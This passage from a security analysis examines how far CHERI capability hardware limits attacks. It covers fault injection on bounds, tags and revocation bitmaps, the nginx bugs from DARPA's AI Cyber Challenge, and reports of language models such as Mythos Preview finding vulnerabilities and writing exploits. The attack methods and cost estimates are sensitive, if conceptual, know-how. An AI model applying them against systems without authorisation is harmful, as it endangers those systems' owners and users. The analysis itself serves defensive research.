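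In the use-after-free test, Schreyer counts one flipped bit, but simulated it with a library function that cleared the marks for a whole 64-byte object, which is four bits at one bit for every 16 bytes. Clearing a single bit would probably be enough, because the sweep looks up only a capability's base. After the sweep, the allocator gave the memory to a new object, and a call through the old pointer ran the new object's function. When Schreyer left the bitmap unchanged, the same program crashed at its first use of the old pointer after the sweep.

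One flipped bit brought back a known overflow in code from the file server ProFTPD, but a published attack that uses this overflow to change many variables in turn still failed. On 64-bit CHERI, the overflow had to cross two arrays of pointers that took up 1,056 bytes, and the input could be at most 1,023 bytes long. On a 32-bit version, the arrays would be small enough to cross, but the attacker would have to restore at least eight tags, each with a separate fault. CHERI can therefore still obstruct an attacker after one of its bounds has failed.

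### From the emulator to a real chip

These counts are minimums, because the emulator changes exactly the intended bit at the right time. On a chip, the same disturbance may also hit neighbouring bits. It might narrow the bounds instead of widening them, or clear a tag that the program needs, forcing the attacker to start again. The emulator also has no error-correcting memory, which could repair a flipped bit before the processor used it.

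Schreyer used a debugger to find the distance from the buffer to the return address, and left address randomisation off. A real attacker could work out the distance from a copy of the compiled program. Without a copy, they would need an information leak or a lot of trial and error. To attack the revocation bitmap, they would also have to know where in physical memory the right bit is. The successful hijack only sent the program back to the same function again and again. To go further, an attacker would need suitable fragments of existing code, and Schreyer did not investigate how common these are. The thesis is therefore much better evidence of which bits matter than of how often an attack would succeed.

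### Who could cause such faults

Physical access gives an attacker the most control. They can make a processor skip instructions by disturbing its supply voltage or clock, without opening the chip. Electromagnetic pulses also work from outside, but are hard to aim at a single bit. A laser is more precise and can be timed to the nanosecond, but the attacker must first remove the chip's packaging and find the right spot, either by studying the chip's layout or by trying one position after another. Someone who owns several identical terminals can practise on them, which is rarely possible with a server in a guarded building.

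Attackers can cause some faults using only software. Rowhammer exploits interference between neighbouring memory cells, which Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer* (2019) traces to the scaling of memory technology. According to Juffinger's *Software-based Fault Attacks* (2025), the problem gets worse with every new generation of memory chips. *ρHammer* (2025), a paper on reviving the attack on newer processor architectures, cites versions that run from a web browser, over a network and on mobile phones.

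CHERI does not prevent the repeated accesses, because the attacker can make them through valid capabilities to their own memory. The neighbouring row may belong to another compartment or program. If it holds a capability, a flipped bit could widen that capability's bounds while its tag stays set. But the attacker can't freely choose which bit flips. Of the 27 bits that encode the bounds in the format Schreyer used, 12 affect only the base, 13 affect only the top and two affect both. Some flips narrow the bounds, and a flip elsewhere in the row may only crash the program.

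Another technique, CLKSCREW, uses software-accessible power controls to make a processor compute wrongly. Schreyer expects remote methods like these to be less precise than a laser, so CHERI should hinder a remote attacker more than one with physical access to the device. This is plausible but was not tested in the emulator.

### How chips protect tags

A capability's bounds are in ordinary memory, so any error correction there covers them too. Tags need extra storage, and its location varies by design. By default, Morello keeps tags in the part of memory meant for error-correcting codes, according to Arm's *Updated Morello Frequently Asked Questions*. These codes are extra bits that let the memory controller detect errors and repair some of them. Cadence, a chip-design software company, reported from a talk by Arm that storing tags there makes single-bit errors harder to resolve. The alternative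 is to reserve some ordinary memory for tags, which requires a second memory access unless the tag is already cached.

The loss of error correction may be avoidable. *HashTag* (Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hash-based code that frees up to 51 bits for tags and can still correct single-bit errors. CHERI needs only four tags for a 64-byte block of memory.

A small system can keep all its tags on the main chip, out of reach of Rowhammer in external memory. Hill (2025), in *Efficient system level support for CHERI Capabilities*, puts the realistic limit for this approach at about 128 megabytes of external memory, which requires a megabyte of on-chip storage at one tag for every 16 bytes. The bounds would remain in external memory, where Rowhammer could still reach them.

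OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has a CHERIoT-based version with more thorough protection. The *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* describes hardware that keeps the tags and the revocation bitmap in a separate on-chip memory and raises a fatal alert if a reply from that memory fails its integrity check. If a bitmap lookup fails during a sweep, the hardware treats the capability as revoked, according to the subsystem's *Theory of Operation*. These measures make a fault more likely to stop the device than to give an attacker access.

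According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for its on-chip memory controller, this protection makes writing less than a full word take three times as long, because the controller has to recompute the integrity bits for the whole word. The design also relies on lockstep, in which two copies of a circuit do the same work and the hardware compares their results, but the OpenTitan specification lists lockstep for the tag subsystem as not yet implemented.

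On a chip that still allows debugging, OpenTitan's debug port can write directly to memory without clearing tags, according to OpenTitan. Someone with access to the port could therefore rewrite a capability's bounds, which is simpler than causing a physical fault. Manufacturers need to disable the port before they sell the device.

### Checking twice

Error correction does not help if the processor skips a check. Running the check on two independent circuits would reveal when one of them skips it, but the extra hardware is expensive, and Schreyer notes that designers use it mainly in safety-critical processors such as those in aircraft. Repeating the store in software does not help either, because the first store may already have done the damage. A program can instead test the address against the bounds in a separate instruction before the store. The attacker then needs two well-timed faults,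 but the program runs an extra test for every store it protects this way.

Schreyer suggests detecting changed bounds with a cryptographic code computed over the whole capability, which the processor would verify at each use. This would also catch changes to the address or permissions, but the code needs space, and verifying it on every memory access could be slow. A similar code over the revocation bitmap is more practical because the system has to verify it only before a sweep, though Schreyer still considers it computationally demanding. Keeping a second copy of the bitmap would be simpler. The thesis does not measure the overhead of any of these defences.

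Voltage and clock monitors, power filters and tamper-resistant packaging make faults harder to cause. Compartments can limit the damage from a hijacked return address, because the attacker still has only that compartment's capabilities. They protect much less against a fault that sets the tag on bytes the attacker wrote, since those bytes can describe a capability to memory outside the compartment.

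## What remains for an automated attacker

From 2023 to 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted bugs in the nginx web server, most of them modelled on past vulnerabilities and common mistakes such as missing length checks. Later, roundofthree moved nginx and these bugs to CHERI, and sent it the organisers' published inputs for triggering the bugs, on a Morello board with revocation turned on. The results therefore give some idea of what an automated attacker could still use on CHERI, although no AI took part in the experiment.

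### Sixteen bugs in nginx

The organisers had released 14 bugs at the time, and roundofthree came across two more during the work:

| Bug | Error | Trap | Counted as mitigated | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | Heap buffer overflow | Yes | Yes | Crash |
| 14 | Overflow of a global buffer | Yes | Yes | Crash |
| 5, 13 | Null pointer | Yes | Yes | Crash, as on a conventional machine |
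| 15 | Overflow between fields | Yes, if the input is long enough | Yes | Crash, or changed fields if the input is shorter |
| 9 | Use after free | No | Yes | Crash on a null pointer |
| 11 | Use after free | No | Yes | Disclosure of host details |
| 10 | Double free | Only if the allocator aborts | Yes | Crash if the allocator aborts |
| 17 | Use after free that leads to a double free | Only if the allocator aborts | Yes | Crash if the allocator aborts |
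| 12 | Heap buffer overflow | Not reachable | Not tested | Unknown |
| Extra 1 | Heap buffer overflow | Yes | Yes | Crash |
| Extra 2 | Zero byte written past the end of a buffer | Yes | Yes | Crash |

In current releases of CheriBSD, the allocator aborts on a double free, so an outsider could still crash a worker process with 14 of the 15 reachable bugs. The other, bug 11, discloses information. roundofthree found no way to run code on CheriBSD with any of the 15. roundofthree wrote an exploit that runs code on a conventional machine, but the exploit depends on the allocator reusing freed memory while an old pointer to it still works, which revocation prevents.

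When nginx starts, it records the machine's processor, memory and operating system. In bug 11, if the administrator has not allowed remote administration, nginx frees this record but keeps the pointer, and a later request can make nginx print the record anyway. roundofthree counts the bug as mitigated, but an attacker who wants only the host details can still get them on CheriBSD while the record is in quarantine.

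The result for bug 15 depended on the input. The faulty code decodes a cookie into a 16-byte field at the start of an 80-byte structure, and the organisers' input decodes to 48 bytes. On Linux, the last of these bytes overwrite a pointer, and nginx crashes when it uses that pointer. On CHERI, the pointer must start at a multiple of 16 bytes, so eight unused bytes precede it. The same input changes two other fields but ends just before the pointer, so nginx does not crash.

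The original input caused a bounds fault only after roundofthree recompiled nginx with sub-object bounds, which stopped it at the seventeenth byte. An input twice as long faulted even without them because it ran past the end of the structure. An automated attacker who saw that crash could easily try shorter inputs.

Bug 12 is an overflow of a fixed-size buffer in code that runs only on Linux, and roundofthree assumes that CHERI would stop it.

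The first extra bug appeared because CheriBSD 24.05 ignored the double free in bug 10. AddressSanitizer stops a program at a double free, but nginx kept running on CheriBSD and reached the extra bug. The planted code copied a request header into the response without reserving space for it. A seven-character value happened to fit, but an eight-character value crashed the worker.

### What AI systems find in C and Java

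The contest's final, in August 2025, used other programs. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, looking for 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that they found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA, the systems found 86 percent of the planted vulnerabilities, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier.

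In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on each program to test how many of these bugs could be found without AI. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The inputs that trigger Java bugs often have to follow complicated formats, and many of the bugs cause delays instead of clear crashes.

The teams' systems found 22 bugs that this fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models, which can read the code and work out what input it expects. In some cases the systems recognized that URL encoding or chains of file shortcuts hid a route to files outside the permitted folder. In another, they built a valid spreadsheet that made a server send a request to an address the attacker chose.

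Java checks array bounds itself, so most vulnerabilities in Java programs are not the kind that CHERI blocks. The programming language is only a rough guide to the type of error, and the organisers chose how many bugs to plant in each language. But the systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. ARPA-H counted 18 of these, 12 of them in Java programs, where CHERI would probably have helped little. Zhang and colleagues later put the total at 25.

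### Why published results favour memory errors

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Most of the bugs it discusses are memory errors, partly because important systems use C and C++ and the researchers know such bugs well.

Memory errors are also easy to verify. If AddressSanitizer reports an invalid access, the bug is real. An earlier Anthropic model reported 112 bugs in Firefox, and all of them were genuine. An automated attacker needs this kind of feedback to work without human help. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that an automated search needs an environment where the agent can experiment and a fast, accurate way to check its answers.

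Heelan gave two language models a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and turned on various protections. The models built more than 40 working exploits, usually in less than an hour each, with a token budget of about $30 a run. The hardest task combined address randomisation, a shadow stack and a sandbox, and one model solved it in just over three hours for about $50. The exploits used known gaps in how the protections work and how developers deploy them, and did not break any of the protections in a new way.

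Both models first turned the bug into a way to read and change any memory in the process. CHERI should block this step, unless the program gives the attacker a capability to that much memory. The later steps are more worrying, because CHERI systems have known gaps, such as pool allocators with loose bounds. Guzairov and colleagues' program already automates the search for a way out of a compartment, which an agent would otherwise have to do step by step.

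CHERI's effect varies across the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the code that the OpenBSD operating system uses to acknowledge network packets. An attacker can choose a number so far outside the expected range that the arithmetic wraps and two contradictory comparisons both come out true. The kernel then writes through a null pointer and crashes, as it also would on CHERI.

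In the video library FFmpeg, the model found that when a frame has 65,536 sections, one section's number equals the value that marks an empty table entry. FFmpeg then writes a few bytes outside a heap buffer. CHERI would catch that write if the capability's bounds match the buffer.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the model on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. It caused 595 crashes in the two least serious categories and took full control of ten programs. CHERI would make the ten takeovers much harder, since such attacks usually forge a pointer. Most of the inputs that caused the 595 crashes could presumably still crash a program, so CHERI would do little to stop an attacker who only wants to shut down a service.

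AI already finds many of the bugs discovered in FreeBSD, the system on which CheriBSD is built. FreeBSD issued eight security advisories in April 2026. The security company AISLE quotes FreeBSD's release lead as writing that six were for issues "found by AI". One bug AISLE found lets an attacker corrupt a privileged program's stack by making the program open too many files, but CHERI's bounds on stack variables should catch this.

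### Bugs that cause no crash

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also finds logic errors reliably. It found flaws in widely used encryption libraries that let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, including a critical one that bypasses certificate checks. It also found many logic errors and injection flaws in web applications, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. An attacker can exploit all of these flaws without breaking CHERI's memory rules.

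One logic error in the Linux kernel would matter much less on CHERI. By design, the kernel gives ordinary programs one of its pointers, which reveals where the kernel is in memory. An attacker on a conventional machine can combine this with a bug that writes to a chosen address, but on CHERI, knowing the address does not let the attacker create a capability to it.

The evidence is weaker for logic errors than for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues give no total, and they could not publish details because most of the flaws were still unpatched in April 2026. They also acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for logic errors. If a shop's program sends someone the wrong invoice, it does not crash, and only a person who knows the shop's rules, or a model that has been given them, can detect the error.

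That may not protect a program for long. An attacker who wants other people's invoices can open two accounts and test whether one can read the other's invoices. Such a test is as fast and reliable as a crash detector, though the attacker has to write a new one for each goal. Heelan checked exploits similarly, by testing whether the program could now do something it normally can't.

### The nearest thing to a test on CHERI

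Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI agent attacks a CHERI system. The closest case is CVE-2026-4747, the stack overflow in FreeBSD's kernel. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit within hours, without human help after the first request. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) describes a separate attempt, three days after FreeBSD announced the flaw, in which Claude wrote two working exploits in about four hours of work.

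FreeBSD was an easier target than usual because its compiler settings left this buffer without the standard protection against stack overflows, and the kernel did not randomise its own address. The test on CheriBSD covered only the first step of an existing attack, an overflow that caused a bounds violation. An agent trying to break into CheriBSD would have noticed the fault and looked for another way in.

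An attack on Apple's hardware suggests how an automated attack on CHERI might go. Apple spent five years building Memory Integrity Enforcement, which makes memory errors harder to exploit on its M5 and A19 chips. Witts (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple's Flagship Security Feature* that a small team at the security company Calif, working with an AI model, got past it in under a week. Their exploit combined two vulnerabilities and changed only data.

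This result is more relevant to the data-only attacks that CHERI allows within a capability's bounds. It does not show that CHERI's bounds checks are weak, because CHERI works differently. The attackers were experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the model could have done alone.

### Why trying again does not help

CHERI's defenders have a strong argument about repeated attacks. Some defences rely on a secret that the attacker has to guess. For example, a processor can give each block of memory one of 16 random labels and require a pointer to have the matching label. If an attacker's pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, and each try is independent, at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability

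> 1 − (15/16)^*n*.

The chance of success is about 6 percent after one try, 51 percent after 11 and 94 percent after 44. An automated attacker can make 44 tries in seconds if the program restarts after each crash.

A CHERI bounds check does not depend on a secret that an attacker could guess, so more computing power does not help. If a capability covers 16 bytes, every attempt to write to the seventeenth through it fails. In *AI has compressed the attack timeline*, the CHERI Alliance writes that CHERI "sharply limits what an automated attacker can achieve", even when there is a bug. The nginx results support this claim for memory errors, but it is too broad because CHERI does not limit authorization errors at all.

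Repetition still helps with attacks that involve chance. An attacker may need several tries to use freed memory before a sweep, and measuring a timing leak often takes many attempts because the signal is noisy. Rowhammer may flip the wrong bits many times before it flips a useful one.

Because CHERI's protection doesn't rely on a secret, an attacker who has the same software can rehearse on their own CHERI machine until an attack works. If the attack depends only on the program's logic, it should then work on the victim's machine at the first attempt, without any telltale crashes.

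Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that are hard barriers from those that only make an attack tedious. They expect the tedious kind to become much weaker, because a model can work through many dull steps quickly. CHERI provides both. Its bounds and tags are hard barriers, but finding a routine that copies one valid capability over another is mostly tedious work. The claim by Microsoft's researchers that the remaining memory bugs are significantly harder to exploit may therefore be less true for an automated attacker than it was for people in 2020.

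### Why one bug may be enough

Cheap search also lets an attacker switch to the errors that CHERI does not block. Suppose an AI system finds *n* bugs in a program, and each has the same independent chance *s* of remaining useful on CHERI. At least one remains with probability

> 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

In Li and colleagues' sample of 439 kernel vulnerabilities, 39 percent remained even with revocation, and 8.2 percent of the sample were access-control violations. As an illustration, suppose the system finds ten bugs and each costs $1,000 to find:

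| Bugs that count as useful | *s* | Chance that at least one of ten remains | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that CHERI leaves | 39% | Over 99% | $2,600 |
| Access-control violations | 8.2% | 57% | $12,200 |
| The same, using only the Linux cases | 3.0% | 26% | $33,800 |
| The same, using only the FreeBSD cases | 25.7% | 95% | $3,900 |

The last column is $1,000 divided by *s*. On these assumptions, CHERI makes a useful bug between 2.6 and 34 times as expensive, depending on what the attacker needs and which program they attack. The increase is substantial, but many attackers could still afford it. A thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one. An attacker can also keep looking after the tenth bug. If 8.2 percent of bugs remain useful under CHERI, finding about 35 gives a 95 percent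 chance that at least one does.

None of these numbers is a forecast. Bugs in the same program are not independent, because programmers repeat their mistakes. In the contest's final, one function in the network program shadowsocks contained five heap overflows with the same cause. CHERI would probably block either all five or none. If the ten bugs in the example were really two groups of five identical mistakes, the chance that an access-control violation remains would fall from 57 percent to

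> 1 − 0.918² ≈ 16 percent.

Bugs also differ in severity. More than a third of the kernel vulnerabilities that CHERI leaves open only let an attacker deny service, and some access-control violations require the attacker to already have special privileges. One missing check on a payment page may be worth more to an attacker than all of these bugs together. The example also assumes that every kind of bug takes the same effort to find, but logic errors probably take more because they are harder to verify.

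The 39 percent also comes from bugs that people and older tools had found and catalogued, and AI systems may find a different mix. If attackers switch to logic errors because memory errors are no longer worth pursuing, CHERI will block a smaller share of the bugs they find, even though it blocks the same bugs as before.

### Chains of bugs

Many attacks need more than one bug, and CHERI is more likely to stop these. If a chain needs three particular bugs and each has an independent 39 percent chance of remaining, the chance that all three remain is 0.39³, or about 6 percent. In the example with ten bugs, an attacker who needs two access-control violations has about a 20 percent chance of finding them, compared with 57 percent if one is enough.

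Mythos Preview failed to remotely exploit any of the memory errors it found in Linux, even after several thousand scans, because the kernel has several layers of defence. But in nearly a dozen cases, starting from an ordinary user account, the model combined two to four bugs to gain full control of the machine.

In one of these chains, the first bug revealed where the kernel was in memory, and the second let the model read an important structure. The third let it write to an object that the kernel had already freed, after it had arranged for a useful structure to take that object's place. On CheriBSD, learning the kernel's address would help the attacker little, and the read would work only through a capability that covered the structure. The write might still work, because CheriBSD's kernel does not revoke old capabilities to its own heap. But any pointer the attacker wrote would have no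 tag, so they would have to reach their goal by changing ordinary data.

An attacker could also design an exploit chain for CHERI from the start. A command injection might give them control of one compartment, a leftover capability might give them access to another, and a confused deputy might complete the attack. CHERI would allow every access these steps need.

After the first exploit, an attacker still has to move between machines, keep their access and copy data out. In January 2026, Heelan was unsure how well models could do this. According to profserious's *The 'Mythos Moment'*, the British government's AI Security Institute has since found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. It was the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview. CHERI does not stop an attacker from moving between machines by using stolen passwords or badly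 configured accounts.

### Crashes as warnings

Heelan expects automation to be harder when a single mistake can end the attempt, for example because the victim notices and shuts the attacker out. CHERI can create this situation because a failed attack often causes a crash. On CheriBSD, the log records a capability fault, and the core dump shows the instruction, the capability and its bounds. A bounds fault in a program that has run without trouble for months is a good reason to investigate.

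The defender has to notice it, though. If nginx restarts its worker automatically and nobody reads the log, the attacker can continue. Limiting restarts makes guessing less likely to succeed. With the 1 in 16 defence, an attacker who gets three tries succeeds about 18 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for 44 tries. On CHERI, such a limit matters mainly for attacks that depend on timing or faults.

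A strict limit on restarts makes it easier to stop the service deliberately, because three bad requests are enough to keep it down. It might be better to restart the service but block the kind of request that caused the crash, or to restart only the compartment that failed. In the CHERI Alliance's article on the FreeBSD flaw, Brooks Davis suggests that a similar approach might let the kernel's remote authentication code fail without crashing the whole machine. CHERI's researchers are still working on this.

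Attacks that break no CHERI rule give no such warning. The web shop that sends the wrong invoice keeps running normally, so its owner has to look for other signs, such as one customer requesting hundreds of invoice numbers in a row.

### The same tools for repair

Defenders can run the same searches before attackers do. They have the source code, and they can fix a bug once for everyone. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, but warn that attackers may benefit first. As of April 2026, the owners of the affected software had fully patched less than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. The model could also turn a published fix into an attack. Given 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

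CHERI gives defenders more time to patch memory errors, because an unpatched overflow is much less likely to let an attacker take over.

Automatic repairs also need checking. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted bugs to two repair agents and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Even the more accurate systems in the final got 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. Unlike a patch, a CHERI bounds check does not require anyone to understand the bug.

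Repair tools also rely heavily on crash reports to find a bug's cause. CHERI makes this easier for memory errors, because the program stops at the first bad access instead of crashing somewhere else later. Errors that pass every check leave no such report. In the final, seven of the Java bugs remained unfixed by either the contestants or the two repair agents. Four were endless loops and another was a text search that certain inputs could make extremely slow, and CHERI would not have stopped any of these five.
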